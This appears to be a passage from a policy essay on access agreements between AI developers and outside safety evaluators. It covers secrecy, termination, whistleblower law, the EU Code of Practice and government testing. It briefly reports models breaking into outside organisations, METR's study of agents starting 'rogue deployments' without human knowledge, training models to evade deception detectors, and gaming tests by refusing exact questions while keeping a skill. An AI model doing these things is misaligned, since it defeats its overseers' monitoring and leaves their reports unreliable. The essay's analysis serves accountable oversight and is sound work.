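For example, a model that can solve 60% of the problems of a certain kind would score about 60% on a new test of 200 such problems. If the developer had trained it on 50 of them and it had memorised the answers, it would get those 50 right and about 90 of the other 150. Its score would rise to about 70% with no change in its real ability. On a test for a dangerous skill, the score could instead be too low, since a developer could train the model to refuse the exact questions while leaving the skill intact.

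*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* calls this half of a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information the other wants to keep secret. The evaluator needs information such as what was in the training data. The developer may have no interest in the test questions, but it wants to be sure that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits. The obvious way to check is to watch what the evaluator sends, which reveals the questions.

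Most tests of closed models run through the developer's API, so the developer could record every prompt and response. Benchmark creators have adapted to this. When OpenAI's o3 was tested on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, its creators let the model attempt only a "semi-private" set and kept the fully private one away from commercial APIs.

The paper compares the problem with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars detected emissions tests, partly from steering wheel position and speed, and made the cars behave differently. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout. There is no suggestion that any developer has cheated in this way, but an evaluator that can't rule it out has a weaker result to publish.

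Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", which means they promise not to store questions or answers. It isn't clear whether evaluators get this, or how they could verify it. The paper considers three other remedies:

- A trusted intermediary could see both sides' secrets and pass on only what each needs. Developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to agree on someone.
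- Cryptography could prove certain facts about a test without revealing the rest. Work so far has mainly protected the developer, and the paper's authors knew of no method to prove that an API operator keeps no logs.
- Secure hardware could run the model and the test together so that neither side sees the other's part. An early demonstration worked only for simple benchmarks and still revealed the model's architecture.

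None of these was ready for routine use in 2025, so evaluators have had to rely mainly on contracts. In its 2023 business terms, OpenAI promised ordinary customers that it would not use their content to improve its services. An evaluator should get at least the same promise, in wording that covers more than training, because a developer could also spoil a test by writing similar questions or by releasing whichever of several checkpoints scores best on it.

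A complete ban on the developer using an evaluator's tests would go too far. If an evaluator finds 40 prompts that get a model to explain how to make a weapon, those prompts may help the developer fix the problem. The contract could let the developer use them on condition that it tells the evaluator which ones it used, so that the evaluator can replace them before the next test. Evaluators can also protect themselves by withholding some questions. A model that scores far better on old questions than on equally hard withheld ones was probably trained on the old ones.

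Deleting all the logs would also be a mistake. Anthropic needed its old logs to discover that its models had broken into outside organisations. A better clause would require the developer to keep the logs of an outside test encrypted and away from the staff who train models. The developer and the evaluator would open them together if they suspected an accident. The developer couldn't monitor the test as it happens under this clause, so for risky cybersecurity tests the evaluator would have to do the monitoring or accept that the developer will see its questions.

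The paper discusses two objections to letting evaluators keep their tests private. The first is that the public needs to see a test to judge its quality. The paper suggests that an accreditation body could assess evaluators instead, and that evaluators could publish more about tests on less sensitive subjects. The second is that developers know their models best and can help evaluators. After an early audit by METR (then called ARC), Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators succeed if it had known more about their approach. The paper's response is that developers could give evaluators more access and information without seeing the tests. This would take longer, because evaluators would have to rediscover things the developer already knew. As a compromise, the evaluator could run its private tests first, then show the developer a few examples and ask what it missed. I expect this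 would work in many cases.

### Bans on building competing models

OpenAI's 2023 business terms forbade customers from using a model's outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. The terms exempted models that classify or organise data, as long as the customer didn't distribute or sell them to others. A similar ban in an access agreement would affect safety research as well as competitors, because researchers often train one model on another's answers.

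An evaluator might train a small model on 5,000 transcripts to recognise when a larger one is being deceptive. That exception would let the evaluator use the detector in its own work. If it released the detector to other evaluators, the exception would no longer apply, and it would have to argue that the detector doesn't compete with anything OpenAI offers. That argument might not succeed, because developers build their own monitoring tools.

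The ban causes even more trouble for research on distillation. To find out how cheaply a rival could copy a model's dangerous skills, a researcher has to try copying them. Even if the resulting model is crude and never leaves the laboratory, a cautious university lawyer could refuse permission, because the terms restrict developing a competing model, whether or not anyone sells it. A university that also releases its own general-purpose models would find it harder still to show that its work doesn't compete.

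This isn't strictly a reach-through right, because the developer doesn't claim ownership of the detector or a share of its income. Its effect on researchers can still be similar to that of DuPont's terms on the Onco scientists. They can do the work, but uncertainty about what may follow makes it less attractive, especially for newcomers without a legal department.

The UBMTA reduces this uncertainty by defining "commercial purposes" through a list of activities, including sales, contract research and manufacturing products for general sale. It adds that academic research doesn't become commercial just because a company sponsors it. An access agreement could take the same approach by forbidding the evaluator to release or sell a general-purpose model trained on the outputs, and expressly allowing detectors and experimental copies that stay on secure computers. It shouldn't adopt the UBMTA's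 list unchanged, because "contract research" would cover evaluators that developers pay.

Developers have reason to be careful about the release of an evaluator's detectors, because a detector may reveal parts of the transcripts it was trained on, and someone could use it to train a model that avoids detection. These risks depend on the tool, so the contract could give the developer a fixed period, such as 14 days, to test a detector for leaks before release. If the developer finds leaks, the evaluator could retrain the detector without the transcripts concerned, or publish the method and keep the detector private.

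## Termination, withdrawal and renewal of access

A developer can switch off an evaluator's account in minutes. The rights to keep transcripts, release a detector or publish a result give an evaluator little protection if the developer can end the agreement before the evaluator has used them.

### Four ways for an agreement to end

Suppose an evaluator has access to a model from 1 March to 30 April 2027 and plans to publish on 31 May.

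| Ending | What happens | Where this leaves the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Access stops on 30 April, as agreed | It has its results, if two months were enough |
| Breach | The evaluator leaks a transcript on 20 March, and the developer ends the agreement | It loses access and may owe damages |
| Termination for convenience | The developer ends the agreement on 20 March without giving a reason | It has less than three weeks of results and probably no legal claim |
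| Withdrawal before publication | The developer allows all the tests, then pulls out on 20 May | It has full results but can't publish anything that relies on the developer's information |

Companies have ordinary reasons to want a right to terminate for convenience, such as budget cuts and cancelled products. But in a testing contract, the same right lets a developer stop work that is going badly for it, and outsiders can't tell why the developer ended the contract.

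The survival clause determines what the evaluator may still do after the contract ends. If it preserves the duty of secrecy but not the right to publish, the developer can silence the evaluator by ending the contract. The publication clause therefore has to survive too, along with the deadline for the developer's review. A duty to return or destroy everything can also deprive the evaluator of the transcripts it needs to answer a critic who says it misread them.

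OpenAI's published excerpts cover secrecy and publication, not termination. METR's description of a pilot project with four companies is the best evidence of how AI agreements end, but biomedical contracts show more of the contract wording.

### The UBMTA's extra year

Either side can end the UBMTA with 30 days' written notice. In NIH's text, the agreement also ends on any date set in the letter for that transfer, when the recipient finishes the research, or when the material becomes generally available elsewhere, for example from a catalogue.

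If the provider gives notice, the recipient can ask for time to finish research in progress, and the provider must then postpone termination by up to a year. For example, a university that has supplied mice gives notice on 1 March 2027, and the agreement is due to end on 31 March. The recipient can ask for a postponement so that its scientist can finish a study of ageing that runs until November. The provider doesn't have to postpone termination if the recipient has broken the agreement, or if there is a cause "such as an imminent health risk or patent infringement".

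This protection doesn't apply when an agreement reaches a date fixed in the letter, so a provider that wants to be able to end access easily can set a short term at the start. The parties could also dispute which other causes "such as" covers. The text doesn't define research in progress, so a follow-up that the scientist has planned but not begun may not count.

When a Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement (UBMTA) ends, the recipient must stop using the material and, if the provider asks, return or destroy what is left. The recipient may either destroy any new strain it has bred or keep it under the old terms. The scientist keeps the data, because these duties cover only biological material. Only the paragraphs on patents and licences, warranties and liability remain in force. The publication paragraph lapses, but this hardly matters because the UBMTA never required secrecy.

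An AI evaluator would need stronger wording because, unlike the scientist with the mice, it doesn't hold the model. The developer could ignore the extra year, cut off access and wait for the evaluator to sue, so the clause would have to require the developer to keep the model running.

Under the catalogue rule, once others supply the material, the recipient is bound only by the least restrictive terms on offer. This rule could apply to AI model access almost unchanged. An equivalent clause would let an evaluator publish, from launch day, whatever an ordinary customer could publish about the released version. OpenAI's supplier wording, however, still requires approval after launch.

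### Coca-Cola's right to stop a study

Coca-Cola has said publicly that the researchers it funds control their own studies and that it can't prevent them from publishing. In *Always read the small print*, Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019) compared these statements with the company's contracts. The contracts came from 129 freedom-of-information requests that U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group Ruskin co-directs, had sent to public bodies in five countries. The requests produced 87,013 pages but only five research agreements, with four universities in the United States and Canada. A lawyer and a public-health researcher read the agreements.

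Several of the agreements let Coca-Cola end a study early without giving reasons. At the University of South Carolina, it had to give only 15 days' notice, after which the researchers had to stop at once and return or destroy its confidential information. A 2012 agreement for a Louisiana State University study of drinks during exercise went further, requiring the researchers to hand over "all work in progress, including incomplete work" if Coca-Cola ended the study early.

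The Louisiana agreement said that Coca-Cola would not approve the content of publications, but it required written approval from both sides for anything published before the final report. If Coca-Cola had disliked the early results, it could have ended the study and collected the data before there was a final report. The researchers would then still have needed its approval to publish, so the clauses together came close to giving Coca-Cola a veto, although no single clause did.

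Steele and colleagues found no evidence that Coca-Cola had used its powers in this way. It did stop one programme with little or no explanation. A South Carolina researcher wrote that the company had not been in touch for several months and appeared to have dropped the work. Nothing in the emails links this to unfavourable results.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the universities could withhold or redact documents, and a researcher who fears termination may soften a conclusion without anyone mentioning it in an email. Five agreements are also too few to show what is typical, and all of them predate the principles Coca-Cola formally adopted in 2016. The company told Food Dive that it had not independently funded such research since that year.

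Researchers could sometimes get better terms by asking. At the University of Toronto, John Sievenpiper objected to a clause that let Coca-Cola approve or reject any communication about the grant, and the company replaced it with a promise that the two sides would consult in good faith. Steele and colleagues suspect that Coca-Cola's existing relationship with Sievenpiper may have helped, so a newcomer might have had to accept the original clause.

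### Nancy Olivieri and the two deferiprone trials

In 1996 a drug company ended trials to stop a researcher from reporting a risk, according to the most thorough inquiry into the case. Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes the iron that builds up in patients who need regular transfusions. The manufacturer, Apotex, sponsored two trials under separate contracts and could end either trial at any time. The 1993 contract, for a randomised trial, let Apotex control the release of data until a year after the trial ended. The 1995 contract, for a long-term trial, had no secrecy clause.

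Early in 1996, Olivieri saw signs in the long-term data that the drug was losing its effect. Apotex disagreed, but the chair of the hospital's ethics board told Olivieri to inform the patients. Olivieri submitted new consent forms on 20 May and sent Apotex a copy. Four days later, Apotex ended both trials and threatened legal action if Olivieri told patients or anyone else about the risk.

The Canadian Association of University Teachers later asked three professors to investigate. Their 2001 report concluded that Apotex had ended the trials to keep Olivieri from informing patients. It also concluded that the company had no contractual basis for its warnings about the long-term data, which nobody seems to have realized at the time. The secrecy clause in one contract had helped deter Olivieri from discussing data it didn't cover.

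Olivieri informed the patients anyway, and in early 1997 identified a second possible risk, that the drug might worsen scarring of the liver. After further warnings from Apotex, Olivieri withdrew a paper from a conference in Malta on legal advice, but reversed the decision on learning that a former collaborator and an Apotex employee would present data from the same trials there as evidence that the drug was safe and effective. As in the Synthroid case, the company's side made its findings public while the researcher faced legal threats.

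Ending the trials also prevented anyone from settling the scientific dispute. Apotex's own expert panel urged the company to restart them, because only more data could show which patients benefited. The company refused, but agreed to resume supplying the drug to some patients outside a trial. It stopped again in October.

The hospital and the university gave Olivieri little effective support for more than two years. During part of that time, the university was negotiating a $30 million donation from Apotex for itself and its hospitals. University policy had allowed a sponsor to impose a year's secrecy after a project ended, and the university announced a change only in 2001. CAUT's investigators advised researchers never to sign a contract that restricts what they can say about risks they find.

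By contrast, a 1998 review for the hospital, led by Arnold Naimark, said that Olivieri had failed to report the second risk promptly to the ethics board. CAUT's investigators replied that the board no longer had authority over the patients, because the trials had ended. Naimark's team maintained that only Apotex's sponsorship had ended. But according to Thompson, Baird and Downie's *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (2002), the team had not known about the 1995 contract.

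Thompson and colleagues were the same three professors, and CAUT had intervened on Olivieri's side in 1999, so their account needs outside support, and two decisions provide some. In December 2001 Ontario's medical regulator, advised by an independent panel, found no reason to act against Olivieri, and a month later the university's dean of medicine dismissed similar complaints. Those decisions concerned Olivieri's conduct, not how dangerous deferiprone was. Health Canada's *Summary Basis of Decision for Ferriprox* records that Canada later authorised the drug.

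### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's pilot in early 2026 gave the companies a quieter way out. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March and had five steps:

1. METR tested each company's internal models, with access to their written reasoning, and collected non-public information from the company.
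2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote one public report on all four.
5. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, for notice rather than approval, and made minor corrections and additions.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the depth of access allowed METR to describe the limits of the risk with fewer caveats than before. The report also argues that regular assessments of a whole company are more promising than testing one model at launch. One reason, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), is that a company may use a powerful model heavily in-house without ever selling it.

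The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting details were therefore cut without notice, and readers have to trust METR's judgement that they weren't important. Anthropic gave readers more information about redactions in its own risk report, where it marked each cut.

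A company in METR's pilot could leave at any point before it approved the release of any non-public information, and METR would not announce its departure. METR calls this a silent exit and lists it among the reasons the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### How a silent exit could change the record

METR offered the companies the option to withdraw silently, partly to protect its relations with them. The offer probably made it easier for them to join, because they were handing over secrets for a process that nobody had tried before, and some might otherwise have refused. A company that withdrew could still have learned from METR's questions, and perhaps from its private report.

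A company could read METR's private report before deciding whether to approve anything for publication, so it could withdraw because the findings were bad. Such withdrawals could bias the public report. Suppose ten companies join a future assessment and six of them monitor their agents poorly. If three of those six withdraw after reading their private reports, the public report covers seven companies, of which three (43%) have poor monitoring. Readers would have no reason to suspect that the true share of the original ten is 60%.

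METR's secrecy rules would make such an exit hard to detect. For projects on unreleased models, METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) limits even the developer's identity to the researchers directly involved, so other staff might not know that a company had taken part.

Nothing suggests that any company left the pilot. The four that stayed are among the largest developers, and METR's main conclusion was uncomfortable for all of them. But the option to withdraw could have affected the report even if no company used it. An evaluator negotiating over a redaction knows that the company can withdraw, and that a report on three companies would be worth less than one on four.

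METR's account of its own judgements fits this concern. METR says it contested relatively few redactions, dropped some unflattering claims, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. Avoiding comparisons makes it harder for readers to tell which company has the weakest safeguards, and it removes one of the main rewards for a company that does better than its rivals.

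METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026, with any companies willing to take part. If one of the original four were missing, readers would notice, but they couldn't tell whether it had refused to join, left halfway through or not fitted METR's schedule.

### The sanction no clause records

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can let the agreement expire and not offer another, instead of terminating it. The developer doesn't have to give notice or break a promise, and the evaluator can't prove that the report was the reason, because developers also change evaluators for reasons unrelated to their reports.

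For late October 2025 to early November 2026, METR's *Updates* lists seven publications from work with Anthropic and three from work with OpenAI. Losing access to either company would remove a large part of METR's work on unreleased models and internal systems. One reader commented under METR's summary of the pilot that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

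METR's bargaining position may be stronger than it appears. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* reproduces a statement from METR's side that it struggles to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. An evaluator with more requests than its staff can handle can more easily turn down a bad contract. But requests from smaller companies don't replace access to the most capable models.

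There is little evidence that AI developers punish critics by withdrawing or not renewing their access. In May 2026, METR said publicly that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR much deeper access that autumn. There is better evidence that evaluators worry about losing access. METR admits that relations with companies affected the pilot, and the Hugging Face investigators, whose repeat visits depended on OpenAI's invitations, have said something similar about their drafting.

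Worry about losing access can distort the record even when each decision to omit a criticism is defensible. Dropping one marginal criticism barely weakens a report, but if an evaluator does this in ten reports, readers may miss a pattern that no single report would have shown. Outsiders can't measure this effect because they see only the criticisms that remain.

### Which remedies would work

Fixed terms would stop a developer from ending a test halfway, if the contract gives it no right to terminate for convenience. But a short term does little to protect an evaluator from non-renewal. An evaluator on eight-week terms, the initial length of Anthropic's September agreement with METR, would face six or seven renewals a year. A two-year term covering every major model would mean one renewal in two years, and would suit the regular assessments that METR prefers. The developer could still remove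 a careless evaluator for breach.

If the developer has to decide on renewal before it sees the results of the current term, it can't easily punish the evaluator for a bad result by refusing to renew. This would work best for tests that the developer can't watch, because a developer that reads the evaluator's logs every day will know how the test is going.

A notice period based on the UBMTA would help with sudden termination, but the UBMTA's one year is too long when a model may be obsolete in six months. The contract could instead list the planned tests and let the evaluator finish them within, say, 60 days of notice, except in emergencies. For example, Anthropic had good reason to pause outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after the break-ins of summer 2026. Such a pause should stop only the dangerous tests, and the evaluator should keep the results it already has.

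An access agreement could require a public statement when the developer withdraws, because notice to the evaluator doesn't inform the public. Steele and colleagues similarly call on companies to publish complete lists of the studies they terminate. The statement might read, "The developer withdrew on 20 May 2027, after receiving our findings." Either side could add a reason. The developer may object that readers will assume the worst, or that the statement would reveal a secret model. Delaying the statement until the model launches or 90 days pass, whichever comes first, would reduce the second problem.

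Some companies might refuse to join an assessment on those terms. A milder rule would let the evaluator publish the number of companies that left, without naming them. In the example of ten companies, readers would learn that three had left and could work out that between 30% and 60% of the original ten had poor monitoring, which is much better than a misleading 43%. This rule would protect anonymity less well in a small industry, where people could often guess who was missing. Letting companies leave silently was a reasonable concession for METR's first attempt, but a regular assessment should at least report how many left.

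None of these statements would reveal that an agreement had simply not been renewed. Outsiders could detect that only if evaluators published the start and end dates of all their agreements, including those that produced no report. They could then see when a long relationship ended soon after a critical finding. One such case would prove nothing, but several involving the same developer would be worth investigating.

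Independent funding reduces an evaluator's financial dependence on developers. Donations provide most of METR's funding. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept gifts from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. That money lets it keep its staff and study public models if a developer stops working with it, so it can refuse terms that an evaluator with less money might accept. But it still uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses, and it can't use donations to buy access to an unreleased model that the owner won't share.

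Outside researchers will need the developer's consent unless the law compels the developer to give access. Common Dreams reports that two experts have called for a federal body that could investigate serious AI incidents and demand documents and testimony. In 2026, Illinois passed the first American law requiring outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*. This kind of requirement makes it harder for a company to avoid scrutiny altogether, but it doesn't by itself stop the company from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one. The rules on choosing and replacing auditors therefore matter as much as the duty to hire one.

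## Laws that override or supplement the contract

Some laws limit what an access agreement can keep secret, even if the agreement contains no exception for them. In the United States, these laws mostly protect people who privately report wrongdoing to the authorities, and give little protection to an evaluator that wants to publish an ordinary test result.

Suppose a developer states in a public risk report that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. A scientist at an outside evaluator reads the developer's internal records under an NDA and finds that the true figure is 60%.

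| Law | Does it protect the scientist? | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Yes, against trade-secret claims | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence |
| US securities rule 21F-17 | Yes, if the false figure may have misled investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission |
| California's SB 53 | No, because the developer doesn't employ the scientist | The state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company |
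| New York's labour law | Probably not | A supervisor or a public body |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes, if EU law applies | The authorities, and in some cases the public |

### Who may report a developer

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to any "individual" who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The scientist qualifies even though the developer does not employ them. The evaluator probably does not qualify, because it is an organisation and American courts usually take "individual" to mean a human being. The immunity covers only claims under trade-secret law, so the developer could still sue for breach of the NDA, though a judge might refuse to enforce it against someone who had gone to the authorities.

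The scientist must suspect that someone has broken a law. SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the 99% figure may well be a violation. If the developer had never published a figure, the scientist might have nothing illegal to report, however dangerous the weak safeguards were.

Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids hindering anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also protects people who aren't employees. In January 2024, JPMorgan's brokerage arm paid an $18 million penalty over agreements that discouraged its customers from contacting the SEC. The rule would help the scientist if the developer had used the 99% figure to sell shares.

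Job protection is narrower. The Supreme Court decided in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects the employees of a public company's contractors as well as the company's own. If the scientist reported suspected fraud at Meta, for example, and the evaluator fired them for it, the scientist might have a claim, but the evaluator probably would not have one if Meta cut off its access because of the report.

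SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of a developer's employees the protection that outside evaluators most need. The developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. A covered employee is someone at the developer whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An outside evaluator's staff are not covered, even if they do the same work with the same records. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have included contractors and unpaid advisers.

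New York amended its RAISE Act in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no whistleblower clause. The state's general labour law protects employees and some individual contractors who report a danger to public health or safety, so it might cover a freelance specialist whom a developer hires directly, but probably not the staff of an organisation such as METR.

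The EU's whistleblower directive is much broader, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including the staff of contractors and suppliers, and a confidentiality clause can't remove that protection. It also protects the whistleblower's organisation, and it counts cancelling a contract for goods or services early as retaliation. A developer that ended an access agreement because of the scientist's report could therefore be breaking the law, though refusing to renew the agreement might be legal. The scientist could go public only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger or a failure by the authorities to act. It is unclear how much any of this would help an American evaluator working in San Francisco.

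Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop, described by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, wanted more legal protection for outside evaluators. The American state laws passed since then have mostly protected employees instead.

SB 53 helps people who read developers' reports. Large developers must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, and they may redact their published documents only for listed reasons, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. They must describe and justify what they cut, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years. This standard is stricter than the one for METR's November assessment, from which Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". But it doesn't apply to evaluators' documents.

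### Bans on publishing reviews

Software companies have restricted the publication of test results for decades. Lawyers call such terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, told customers they could not publish test results or reviews without its consent. When the magazine Network World printed an unfavourable review of Network Associates' firewall in 1999, the company objected, citing the ban.

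New York's attorney general sued Network Associates, and in January 2003 a state court ordered the company to stop using the wording. The company had presented its ban on publishing reviews as one of several "rules and regulations", but it was not in the licence agreement. The court found this deceptive because customers might think that publishing a review was against the law. It did not decide that every ban on publishing test results is invalid.

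This reasoning hardly helps an AI evaluator. When METR signed an NDA that gave OpenAI the right to approve its posts, it knew what the restriction meant and that it came from the contract. Congress went further than the New York court in the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids bans on reviews in standard-form contracts. But the Act applies only if the seller imposed the contract on an individual who had no real chance to negotiate, so it might protect someone who reviews a public chatbot, but not an organisation that negotiated for early access.

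A dispute over an oil well is a closer precedent. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), the well's operators hired a surveying company and made it promise to keep its results secret. The survey showed that the well slanted under a neighbour's land, and the surveyors told the neighbour. The operators sued the company for breach of contract. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the promise because doing so would have helped conceal a crime.

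Like AI evaluators, the surveyors were outside experts who had promised secrecy to the company whose property they were testing. But they had found evidence of theft, whereas a developer whose model fails a safety test has usually not committed a crime. Without a crime, a court is likely to enforce a secrecy clause that two organisations negotiated.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but doesn't require outside evaluators. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test a model before its release. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed, or if they looked for evaluators early and couldn't find any. A public call open for 20 business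 days would count as looking.

Evaluators must agree to protect any confidential commercial information they receive. In return, the signatory must give them appropriate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without express permission. This restriction helps prevent developers from training on the tests.

The Code's promise not to retaliate covers only models already on the market. A signatory must give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to these models, and it may not sue them or suspend their accounts over their work if they meet five conditions:

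- They do not deliberately disrupt the service.
- They do not deliberately misuse confidential user data.
- They do not use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public.
- They do not use their findings to make threats.
- They follow the developer's public procedure for disclosing flaws.

That procedure must not delay publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, unless publication would materially increase a systemic risk. For an unreleased model, the contract still sets how long the developer can delay publication.

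OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first companies to sign the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Code is voluntary, but the Act is binding, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties under the Act. A signatory that ignores the Code loses a convenient way to show that it complies with the Act. Meta, which hasn't signed the Code, has to show this by other means. An evaluator that gets too little access can complain to the Commission's AI Office, but the Code doesn't give it a right to sue.

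The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so and demand access on their behalf. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. These experts don't need the developer's invitation, but they too must protect its trade secrets.

The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents, but the scope of this duty is uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The whistleblower directive protects reports of breaches, so an evaluator who knew about an unreported incident would first have to work out whether the developer had broken the law.

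### When the tester is a government

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST, the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, described what the agreements allow but did not publish them with the announcement:

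- CAISI may test models before and after release.
- Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed.
- Evaluators from other parts of government may take part.
- Tests can take place in classified settings.

NIST did not mention who approves publication, how long CAISI keeps transcripts or whether a company can withdraw halfway through a test.

The terms can also change under a new administration. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements in 2024, under President Biden. NIST reported in May 2026 that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) referred to "updated MOUs".

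Federal law strongly protects secrets that companies share with a government laboratory. Many laboratories use a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard contract for joint research with outside partners. NIST's announcement does not give the legal form of the CAISI agreements, but the rules for CRADAs show how far the protection can go. The laboratory may not disclose a partner's trade secrets or confidential commercial information. It may also withhold results of the joint research for up to five years if they would have counted as trade secrets or confidential commercial information had they come from the company. Under those rules, the government could withhold such a result from a May 2026 test from public-records requests until May 2031. Under OpenAI's wording for researchers, by contrast, secrecy normally ends after two years.

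The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority. A METR employee who leaked the same information would more likely face a civil lawsuit.

Classification adds secrecy that the developer can't waive. Suppose CAISI finds in a classified test that a model gives useful help with nuclear weapons. The developer might want to publish the finding to explain why it is delaying the launch, but only the government can declassify it. This is sometimes sensible, because government specialists may be the only people who can tell which answers are dangerous. But the government may also have its own reasons to hide a result, for example if it uses the model.

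Even the rules for these reviews can be secret. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House then decided not to publish the finished framework. In Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy too. A company left out of the discussions has to negotiate without knowing what the government expects of its larger rivals.

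Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, accepts the case for early testing but wants Congress to write the rules. These rules would specify which models and risks the government may examine, protect trade secrets, set deadlines and require some public reporting. Public reporting would help outside researchers most, because they could at least learn that a test had taken place and what kind of risk it covered.

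The British government discloses only slightly more about its terms. It has published broad memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but they are not legally binding and do not set out the detailed conditions for tests by the AI Security Institute. British civil servants also work under official-secrets law, and freedom-of-information law exempts some confidential and commercially sensitive material. The institute has published some unflattering results, including a report on the July 2026 incident that named the models involved. Evidently its agreements allowed this or the companies consented.

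### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord that commits each company to four layers of checks. The third layer is an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the company's own controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The other layers are the company's controls, an internal team that checks them, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

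This is a narrower job than most METR and Apollo Research evaluations. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring runs as designed without asking whether the design would catch a model trying to evade it. Under the four layers, the findings also go to the board, and the auditor is not promised a right to publish them. A company could meet its commitments and still keep the right to approve anything made public.

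The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies "have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Duball found that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In the same article, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

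On 3 December the White House added dates to the companies' pledges. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim for a meeting of its board committee by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have four weeks to find an auditor and agree a contract. OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to count evaluators they already work with. A company without an existing evaluator will probably offer its standard terms, and an auditor that wants the job will have little time to negotiate over publication.

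### Amodei's proposal for legislation

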